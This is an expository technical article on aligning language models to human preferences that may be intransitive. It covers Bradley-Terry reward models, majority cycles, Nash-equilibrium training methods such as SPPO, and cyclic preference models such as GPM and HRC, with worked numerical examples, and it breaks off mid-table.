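# Aligning language models to diverse and possibly intransitive human preferences: what the experiments show

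## Pairwise preferences, disagreement and cycles

Preference alignment is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of documents, and at that point it often answers questions badly. Developers then show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which one is better, and adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people chose. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score meant to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

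The method assumes that one number per answer can summarise what people want. But people want different things, and their combined judgements can form a cycle, in which a majority prefers answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences that contain a cycle are called intransitive. Some researchers build models that can represent cycles, while others regard most cycles as error and filter them out of the data. Others want to align models to separate groups of people, whose disagreement is lost when developers pool everyone's judgements.

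### How raters compare answers

A rater is a person who compares or scores model answers. A typical set-up comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user. Raters saw a query with two responses side by side and rated which one they would rather receive on a five-point scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The researchers discarded 151 of the 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour, which left 821 from 87 people.

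Other designs are common. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes the eight-point scale with no midpoint that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, and interfaces that collect only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Whatever the scale, almost everyone reduces each judgement to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, which discards the strength of the preference. On a scale without ties, a rater who sees no difference between two answers still has to pick one, and the resulting record looks the same as one from a rater with a strong preference.

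Each record therefore holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt is a question about how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one is the advice "Just say you were busy". Few people would disagree with that label. Lambert's example is harder to label because it compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models. There is no correct choice, and sensible readers may prefer different poems.

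The preference probability is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers one answer to another for the same prompt. If every rater has a full ranking of the possible answers, it equals the share of raters who rank the first answer above the second. Researchers can seldom calculate this share directly from a dataset. In one experiment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, for example, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled a single comparison for each prompt. A single comparison cannot distinguish a preference probability of 55 per cent from one of 95 per cent, so a model has to estimate the probability from comparisons of similar answers elsewhere in the data.

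### One score per answer

A scalar reward model gives each answer one number and derives preferences from differences between the numbers. The standard form is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(A)$ for the score of answer A. The model sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

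Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change these chances. To fit the model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's true score plus a random disturbance, and picks the answer with the larger total. The formula holds if the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. This model assumes that all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only by chance.

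No choice of scores can produce a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, then A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, so C cannot beat A. This argument does not depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the answer a majority prefers has the higher score, by any margin. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and higher-ranked answers can be given higher scores.

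The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles and also constrains the strength of preferences, because it assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If raters prefer A to B 65 per cent of the time and B to C 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 65 to 35 and 75 to 25, and the model predicts that they prefer A to C about 85 per cent of the time. Real raters might also prefer A to C, but only 60 per cent of the time. That mismatch would be evidence against the Bradley-Terry formula, but not evidence of cycles.

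### A cycle among consistent raters

Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, since the first and last groups both rank A higher. Similarly, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as a majority cycle. Social-choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, call this the Condorcet paradox.

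In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what scalar reward models learn from such data. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by average win rate, which is the probability that an answer is preferred, averaged over its opponents. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

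A short proof by Kim and colleagues explains why. At the best-fitting scores, the slope of the likelihood is zero for every answer, which means that

$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

The left side is the sum of answer $i$'s actual win rates, and the right side is the sum of its predicted win rates. The predicted sum rises with an answer's score, so the answer with the larger actual sum must have the higher score. The fit matches these sums, but its predicted win rate may be wrong for every pair.

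In the example, B wins 35 per cent of its comparisons with A and 75 per cent of those with C, an average of 55 per cent. A averages 52.5 per cent and C averages 42.5 per cent. Fitting the scores to equal numbers of each comparison gives about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 48% |
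| B against C | 75% | 58% |
| C against A | 60% | 43% |

The fitted model ranks B first, although B loses to A by almost two to one. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities, but this one contradicts two. It would predict individual judgements correctly exactly half the time, while the ranking A, B, C would be correct 60 per cent of the time.

That B loses to A is not by itself a decisive complaint. Every answer here loses to some other, so the same objection applies to any single choice, and B does have the best average record. A rule that looks for the answer with the mildest worst defeat would pick A, which never falls below 40 per cent. The Nash policy, a policy that no other beats more than half the time, mixes all three answers. (A policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers.)

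The dependence of Bradley-Terry scores on how often each pair occurs is harder to defend. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. If a dataset instead contained twice as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the scores in the example would put A first, then B, then C. The winner would change because of how the pairs were sampled, even though no rater had changed their mind. The people who chose the sampling method may never have thought of it as a decision about values.

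### Where an observed cycle comes from

A single rater's preferences may be circular, forming an individual cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built an experiment around a known paradox about comparing gambles that could produce such cycles. Take three lotteries with equally likely prizes: the first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first pays more than the second in five cases out of nine, the second more than the third in five out of nine, and the third more than the first in five out of nine. Anyone who always chooses the lottery that will probably pay more therefore has circular preferences without making any mistake. The same could happen to a rater who compares answers on three qualities and prefers whichever is better on more of them. Liu and colleagues exclude such raters by assumption, arguing that a model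 could not be aligned with even one of them.

In the 40/35/25 example, every individual is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their preferences are aggregated. Aggregation can also create cycles in the choices of a single language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines the choices that models make when given the same comparisons repeatedly. It proposes that a model draws on several coherent orderings and that pooling its choices creates the cycles, which researchers usually treat as noise around one true ordering.

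A change of criterion between comparisons has the same effect within one person. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who repeatedly offers his supervisor a choice of two meeting places. She prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each in 20 of 30 cases. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her majority choices therefore form a cycle, although her preferences on any given day form a consistent ranking.

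Raters of model answers have many opportunities to change criteria in this way. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), they interpret words such as "helpful" and "honest" differently, and when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses they judge it by whichever aspect stands out. Sometimes the instructions also change. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, combines comparisons that raters made on helpfulness with comparisons they made on harmlessness, and the data given to the reward model does not mark which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, compared with 25.1 per cent for one trained on the combined data. They did not look for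 cycles, but the result shows that an unrecorded change of criterion can have practical consequences.

Researchers also create cycles deliberately by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does this with UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each prompt and separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness. It selects three answers such that A is better than B on one quality, B is better than C on another, and C is better than A on a third, then labels each pair by the quality that completes the cycle. These constructed cycles can test whether a model is able to learn a cycle, but they are not evidence that any rater or group of raters has cyclic preferences.

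Random error can also produce cycles, even when a rater has a fixed ranking of three answers. If she misjudges each pair independently with probability $e$, her three verdicts form a cycle when she errs only in comparing the top answer with the bottom one, or when she errs on both of the other pairs but not on that one. The probabilities of these two cases add up to $e(1-e)$. An error rate of 10 per cent therefore produces a cycle in 9 per cent of triples, and pure guessing produces one in 25 per cent.

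Error rates well above 10 per cent are plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better, so the researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for testing models. If independent errors at a constant rate explained all of the disagreement, 68 per cent agreement would correspond to an error rate of 20 per cent, and a rater with perfectly consistent preferences would show a cycle in 16 per cent of triples. These estimates are only a rough guide, because the sample is very small and some participants may have changed their minds.

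### Weak stochastic transitivity

Since people do not always choose the same way twice, researchers need a version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. The most common is weak stochastic transitivity: if $P(A \succ B) \geq \frac{1}{2}$ and $P(B \succ C) \geq \frac{1}{2}$, then $P(A \succ C) \geq \frac{1}{2}$. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* sets out both this and a strong form, which requires, under the same conditions, that $P(A \succ C)$ be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies both.

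The 40/35/25 population and the supervisor with her three buildings both violate weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that such a violation is evidence against the hypothesis that there is one fixed ranking and every departure from it is random error, but does not show that anybody has intransitive preferences. Even the evidence against a fixed ranking depends on the true probabilities violating the condition, because a small sample can violate it by chance.

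They recommend another test, which asks whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the probabilities. Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, since agreeing with all three would make it circular. So if raters all have consistent rankings, $P(A \succ B)$, $P(B \succ C)$ and $P(C \succ A)$ cannot add up to more than 2. Researchers usually write this as a triangle inequality:

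$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \leq 1.$$

In the 40/35/25 example the three probabilities add up to 2, the highest total possible when each rater applies a fixed ranking. In a constructed cycle where every link has probability 1, they add up to 3, so no population of such raters could have produced that cycle.

As *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out, neither condition implies the other. The 40/35/25 population satisfies the triangle inequality but fails weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter et al. describe the reverse case, a colleague of the student's supervisor who prefers A to B 90 per cent of the time, B to C 90 per cent and A to C 70 per cent. He comfortably satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, because someone who always had some consistent ranking in mind would prefer A to C at least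 80 per cent of the time.

### Disagreement without cycles

With three answers, a majority cycle is impossible if there is one answer that no rater ranks last, however much the raters disagree about the rest. If the last 25 per cent of raters in the example ranked the answers C, B, A instead of C, A, B, the three groups would still have three different favourites, but no rater would put B last. B would then beat A with 60 per cent and C with 75 per cent, and C would beat A with 60 per cent, so the majority ranking would be B, C, A, without a cycle.

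Liu and colleagues show that, with three answers, a majority cycle exists if and only if the shares of raters who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A are all above one half or all below it. When they randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle. They call this probability "not small", but it is not an estimate for actual raters, because there is no reason to think that their opinions are a random draw.

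Liu and colleagues also prove that, for any panel of three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from a Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight and a rater picks first place, then second, and so on, with probabilities proportional to the weights of the remaining answers. In this model, the share of the population that prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population as a whole therefore has no cycle. The theorem concerns panels of limited size, where chance can decide close majorities. If all the weights are equal, every pair is tied in the population, and chance decides every majority however many raters there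 are.

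## The case for models that represent cycles

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 40/35/25 population ranks B first, and nobody could tell from its scores that 65 per cent of people prefer A to B. Some researchers regard this as a needless loss of information. Raters supply comparisons, so developers could train a model to predict them directly, without giving each answer its own score. They could then judge a policy by how often people prefer its answers to those of other policies.

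*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) and *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) develop this argument. It holds even if no individual has circular preferences, because majority preferences can still form cycles. Swamy and colleagues add that the pooled judgements of many people are unlikely to be transitive. This is an empirical claim, and their mathematics requires only that cycles be possible.

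Both groups replace the scalar reward model with a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the first. Developers can start by prompting a language model to choose the better of two answers, then train it further on human comparisons. A flexible enough model can represent all three preferences in the cycle, at 65, 75 and 60 per cent. Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends much less on how developers sampled the pairs. Given enough data, adding more comparisons of B with C can change Bradley-Terry scores but not the preference model's prediction for A against B.

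They also object to maximising scores for a reason that applies even without cycles. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 100 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 10 against 1, but under the Bradley-Terry formula raters prefer the first policy's answer about 66 per cent of the time. The conflict disappears if a policy can give the best answer every time. As Swamy and colleagues note, when one set of scores explains all the preferences, the policy with the highest score is also the one that no other policy beats.

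### The preference game

Imagine two players who each choose a policy. Someone draws one answer from each policy and shows both to a random rater, and the player whose answer the rater prefers wins. For a single prompt, the first player's chance of winning is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y, y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y'),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$. The second player wins the rest of the time. Munos and colleagues propose to train the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

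$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The two players have the same options, so neither has an advantage, and von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that there is a Nash policy, one that wins at least half the time against every opponent. Social-choice theorists call it the Minimax Winner or von Neumann winner.

In the 40/35/25 example, no single answer can be the Nash policy, because each one loses to another. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities with which a mixed policy gives A, B and C. Compared with a 50 per cent win rate, an opponent who always gives A gains 15 percentage points when the policy gives B and loses 10 when it gives C. The opponent breaks even if $15b = 10c$. The same reasoning for B and C gives $15a = 25c$ and $10a = 25b$. The only probabilities that satisfy all three equations and add up to 1 are 50 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B and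 30 per cent for C.

| Opponent always gives | Wins when the policy gives A | Wins when it gives B | Wins when it gives C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | 0.2 × 65% = 13% | 0.3 × 40% = 12% | 50% |
| B | 0.5 × 35% = 17.5% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 0.3 × 75% = 22.5% | 50% |
| C | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 0.2 × 25% = 5% | 0.3 × 50% = 15% | 50% |

Each answer wins exactly half the time against the Nash policy, so any mixture of answers does too. The duality gap measures how far another policy is from this break-even point. It is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half, so it is zero for the Nash policy. A policy that always gives B loses to A, its strongest opponent, 65 per cent of the time, so its gap is 0.30.

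### Mixing answers and satisfying people

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy reflects the diversity of human preferences better than the policy that maximises Bradley-Terry scores. In their example, three types of people each care about only one of the three comparisons between three answers, and their combined preferences form a cycle. The score-maximising policy always gives the first answer if the first type makes up slightly less than a third of the population, and always gives the second if that type makes up slightly more. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases, and these shares change smoothly with the makeup of the population.

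In an even simpler example from Swamy and colleagues, half the population prefers one option and half prefers the other. A tiny error in a reward model could put one option ahead, and a policy that maximises the reward would then choose it almost every time, leaving half the people dissatisfied.

The Nash policy offers less protection than these examples suggest. When raters split 50–50 between two answers, every policy is a Nash policy, including one that always pleases the same half. At 51–49, the only Nash policy always gives the majority's answer. The policy mixes answers in the examples above because the preferences form a cycle. In the earlier variant without a cycle, where the last 25 per cent of raters rank the answers C, B, A, the Nash policy always gives B, although 65 per cent of raters have a different favourite.

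Even within a cycle, an answer's share of the Nash policy is a poor guide to its popularity. With three answers, each one's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Suppose 5 per cent of raters change their ranking from A, B, C to B, A, C. Support for A over B falls from 65 to 60 per cent, and the other pairwise results stay the same. A's share then rises from 50 to about 56 per cent. The policy sets the shares so that every opposing answer breaks even against it, and a developer who wanted popular answers to appear more often would need a different rule.

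Another attraction of the Nash policy is that if two populations share the same one, merging them leaves it unchanged. Swamy and colleagues consider this valuable when developers reuse preference data, and note that no rule that always picks a single answer can combine it with the other consistency properties they list.

### Staying close to a reference model

A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible texts, and nobody knows the true preference probabilities for most of them. *RSPO* (2025) notes that the preference model may be accurate only for answers similar to the starting model's. PairRM, a commonly used preference model, has just 0.4 billion parameters. A policy that drifts far from the starting model may produce answers that the preference model wrongly rates as winners.

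Developers therefore penalise each player for moving away from a reference model $\mu$, usually the language model before preference training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$V_\beta(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

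The first player tries to make $V_\beta$ large and the second tries to make it small. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains why the penalty guarantees a single solution: it makes the payoff strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's. The 50–50 case above, where every policy was a solution, can no longer occur. At the equilibrium both players use a policy that satisfies

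$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model $\mu$ and gains weight according to how often it beats the policy's answers. The policy stays close to $\mu$ when $\beta$ is large and can approach a Nash policy when $\beta$ is small.

The penalised solution can lose to some opponents more than half the time. In the 40/35/25 example, with a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time and $\beta = 0.1$, the solution gives A about 44 per cent of the time, B 32 per cent and C 24 per cent. An opponent who always gives A beats it 52 per cent of the time. A developer who trains with the penalty gives up some of the guarantee in return for protection against errors in the preference model.

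### Learning by self-play

One way to find a Nash policy is to train two policies against each other, but this takes twice the memory and is notoriously unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy can play against itself instead, because the game is symmetric and two players that start with the same policy and update it by the same rule stay identical. In their method, a preference model compares several samples from the policy, and each sample's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, not language models.

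Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed a language-model method with almost the same name, SPPO. It rests on an older algorithm for solving games, the multiplicative weights update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy in round $t$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Answers that often beat the current policy become more likely in the next round. Nobody can apply this formula directly to every possible text, so SPPO approximates it as follows.

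1. For each prompt, sample several answers from the current policy.
2. Use the preference model to compare these answers with one another, and average each answer's results. The average, $\hat P(y \succ \pi_t)$, estimates how often the answer beats the current policy.
3. Adjust the language model to minimise the squared difference

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2.$$

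4. Treat the adjusted model as the current policy, and repeat.

An answer that wins 70 per cent of its comparisons should thus gain $0.2\eta$ in log-probability, and one that wins 30 per cent should lose the same amount. The exact update also requires a normalising term, a sum over all possible answers. SPPO replaces this term with a constant, which leads to the one half in the formula, also the rate at which any policy beats itself.

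*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes SPPO as the game of Munos and colleagues without the penalty for leaving a fixed reference model. The policy can therefore drift far from that model over several rounds, so *RSPO* restores a penalty. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticizes the size of SPPO's steps because SPPO uses the preference model's margins without correcting them. S-SPPO adjusts those margins according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

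The exact update can also move a policy away from the Nash policy, as it does in the 40/35/25 example. If each answer starts at one third and $\eta = 10$, the shares after one round are about 37 per cent A, 44 per cent B and 19 per cent C. B gains most because it has the best average record against the starting policy. A then gains because it does well against a policy that often gives B. After three rounds the shares are 77, 18 and 5 per cent, much further from the Nash policy's 50, 20 and 30 than at the start.

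A smaller step would slow this movement but would not reverse it. When the Nash policy breaks even with every answer, as it does here, the exact update changes the policy's distance from it by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac{1}{2}\right)} \geq 0.$$

The inequality holds because the exponents average to zero under $\pi_t$. The current policy spirals outwards around the Nash policy. The average of the policies from all rounds converges if the step size is small enough for the number of rounds, and the guarantees of Swamy and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues both apply to this average. But developers normally keep only the latest policy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, for example, runs SPPO for three rounds and compares the policies from the third.

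Munos and colleagues designed the Nash-MD algorithm to avoid this problem. The current policy plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model, formed by multiplying powers of their probabilities. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the solution of the penalised game. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every answer, which neural networks do not do.

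### How GPM represents a cycle

All these methods need a preference model that can represent cycles. The most direct kind takes the prompt and both answers together as input, but comparing every pair then requires 10 runs for five answers and 4,950 for a hundred. Its prediction may also change when the two answers swap places.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference embedding Model, or GPM, which reads each answer once and turns it into a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, so each answer is a point in a plane. If answer $i$ has the vector $(a_i, b_i)$, its score against answer $j$ is

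$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j = \ell_i \ell_j \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the length of a vector and $\theta$ its angle. GPM turns this score into a probability just as the Bradley-Terry model does with a difference between two scores. Swapping the answers changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

An answer beats every other answer that lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it. If answers A, B and C are vectors of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then B lies 120 degrees anticlockwise from A, C from B, and A from C. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which forms a cycle. Each win has a score of $\sin 120° \approx 0.87$, which corresponds to a probability of about 70 per cent.

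The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which each answer has the vector $(r, 1)$, where $r$ is its scalar score. The formula then gives $r_i - r_j$. All such points lie on a straight line to one side of the origin, so their directions span less than 180 degrees and no cycle can occur.

GPM needs only a hundred runs of the language model to compare a hundred answers, the same as a scalar reward model. It also has to combine the vectors for each pair it compares, but that takes only a few multiplications, far less compute than a run of the model. Compute grows linearly with the number of answers in the sense that each answer needs one run.

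Longer vectors provide more planes, and the model adds up the scores from each. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2n$ numbers per answer are enough to represent any table of skew-symmetric scores among $n$ answers. In their experiments, they used two to eight numbers per answer, scaled every vector to length 1, and let the prompt determine the overall strength of the preferences.

With a single plane, this last restriction rules out the 40/35/25 population, whose three preference probabilities correspond to scores of 0.62, 1.10 and 0.41. The angles between three vectors in a cycle add up to 360 degrees, so their sines are proportional to the sides of a triangle, and none can exceed the sum of the other two. But 1.10 is more than 0.62 plus 0.41. Adding a second plane makes these scores possible, because vectors with a total length of 1 can then have different lengths in the first plane.

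Zhang and colleagues also change the game's payoffs from win rates to average scores. Their training method, General Preference Optimization, is otherwise similar to SPPO. Scores are logarithms of odds, so nearly unanimous preferences count for more. In the 40/35/25 example, the equilibrium becomes about 52 per cent A, 19 per cent B and 29 per cent C. This differs only slightly from the equilibrium under win rates, but a policy that is unbeatable by average score may still lose slightly more than half of its comparisons against another policy.

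### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Some answers are better than others in almost everyone's eyes, even if the rest form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* argues that GPM mixes these two patterns together, and proposes the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) to separate them. HRC gives each answer a scalar score and a GPM vector, and adds the results:

$$s_{\text{HRC}}(i \succ j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{GPM}}(i \succ j)}_{\text{cycle}}.$$

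The idea comes from a theorem in game theory. Each answer is ranked by its average score against all the answers, counting its score against itself as zero. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the original scores leaves a remainder in which every answer's average is zero. For the 40/35/25 population, the averages used for the ranking are 0.16 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.23 for C.

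| Comparison | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| B against C | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| C against A | 0.41 | −0.30 | 0.71 |

The ranking part puts B first, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and the rest is an even cycle, which three vectors 120 degrees apart represent perfectly. HRC can therefore fit this population with vectors of equal length in one plane, while GPM needs a second plane to do so.

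The separation is unique only if the cyclic part averages to zero, which happens when the vectors average to zero. Training does not ensure this. In one trained model that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* examined, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half the length of a single vector. The component for cycles had evidently learned some of the ranking too, so its output is not a clean measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

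*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also claims that GPM cannot always represent preferences in which some answers form a cycle and another answer beats them all. According to its theorem, a single plane is not enough, and for any fixed number of planes there is some cycle for which no choice of vectors works.

The first half is correct. In a single plane, an answer that beats all the others must have them all within 180 degrees anticlockwise of it, and answers confined to half a circle cannot form a cycle. The second half does not follow from the proof, which covers only one representation of the cycle. The proof spaces the answers evenly around a circle, repeats that arrangement in every plane, and shows that no vector for the extra answer beats them all. To establish the theorem, it would have to rule out a dominant answer for every representation of the cycle.

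A construction earlier in the same proof is a counterexample. It arranges the cycle in the first plane and gives all its members the same vector in the second, where they tie. The dominant answer is at the origin in the first plane, so it neither wins nor loses there. In the second plane it is a quarter turn clockwise from the others and beats them all. The construction works for a cycle of any length, and lengthening the vectors in the first plane would reproduce the exact scores from the supposedly impossible case.

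A GPM with one more plane can represent anything that HRC can, at least if vectors may have any length. A scalar score is equivalent to a plane whose vectors have the form $(r, 1)$, so HRC is a GPM with one restricted plane. HRC may still help in practice, because a model may learn a ranking more easily when it has a component dedicated to ranking. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports faster learning on constructed data with a cycle and a dominant answer, which would support this more modest claim.

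It also introduces a version of SPPO that changes the weights of the ranking and cyclic parts between rounds. In round $t$ the ranking part has weight $1 + \lambda/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part $1 - \lambda/\sqrt{t}$. Over many rounds both weights approach 1, and the average policy approaches the Nash policy. But the main experiments use $\lambda = 1$ and only three rounds, so the ranking part has weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58, and the cyclic part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. With these weights the 40/35/25 population shows no cycle in any round. B comes first in round one, and A comes first in rounds two and three. Any success in those experiments is therefore weak evidence that training on cycles helps.

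### Leaders, chains and larger games

In the game of Munos and colleagues, both players choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer before replying. In the 40/35/25 example, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader does best by always giving A, because A loses by a smaller margin than B or C does. Mixing answers no longer helps, since the follower sees which one the leader has given.

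One argument for this approach is that the leader can settle on a single answer. Another is that training also produces a follower, a policy that improves on a draft, and a developer could use it when a user asks for a better answer. If preferences form a cycle, however, the follower would replace A with C, C with B, and B with A again, without end, and a majority would approve of each change.

A Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the current state, yields a policy without a game. The chain starts at any answer, draws another at random, and switches to it with the probability that a rater prefers it. Over many repetitions, the share of time spent on each answer becomes that answer's probability in the policy. For the 40/35/25 population, the shares are about 36 per cent A, 37 per cent B and 27 per cent C.

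This policy reflects the strength of preferences even where there is no cycle. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, each answer's share is proportional to $e^r$, so an answer that 49 per cent of people prefer to its only rival appears 49 per cent of the time, whereas the Nash policy would never give it. However, the Markov chain policy lacks the Nash policy's guarantee against defeat. In the example, an opponent who always gives A beats it about 53 per cent of the time.

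*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* lists a multiplayer game among the methods that followed the work of Munos and colleagues. A policy that trains against several opponents is less able to exploit the weaknesses of just one. Whether this changes the target of training depends on how the game defines payoffs. If each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, a policy shared by all players is an equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash policy of the two-player game. In that case, extra players may make training steadier without changing its target.

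The target changes if a rater sees all the answers at once and picks a favourite. With three players and the 40/35/25 population, the equilibrium in which all players use the same policy is about 48.5 per cent A, 26.2 per cent B and 25.3 per cent C. B appears more often than in the two-player game and C less often, even though the raters' rankings are the same.

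## The case that most cycles are measurement error

General preference models preserve cycles as information, but some researchers consider them measurement error. Most of their evidence concerns LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of human raters. Having a judge compare every pair in a set of answers is cheap, so its cycles are easy to find.

Judges sometimes make random mistakes, which can turn a clear order into a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Training on these verdicts pushes the policy once towards each answer and once away from it, and a reward that depends on win rates treats all three alike because each has one win and one loss. If A is really the best answer, the developer has paid for three comparisons that don't show it. If the cycle is genuine, equal rewards are reasonable. The case for removing cycles therefore depends on how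 many of them are mistakes.

### How noise produces cycles

If a judge gets each comparison wrong independently with probability $e$, three answers with a true order form a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$. Larger sets contain more pairs and so more chances for a cycle. For a set with $m$ pairs, the probability that the judge produces a particular ranking that reverses $k$ pairs of the true order is $e^k(1-e)^{m-k}$. The sum of these probabilities over all possible rankings is the chance of no cycle, and one minus that sum is the chance of at least one.

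| Error rate per comparison | 3 answers | 4 answers | 5 answers | 7 answers |
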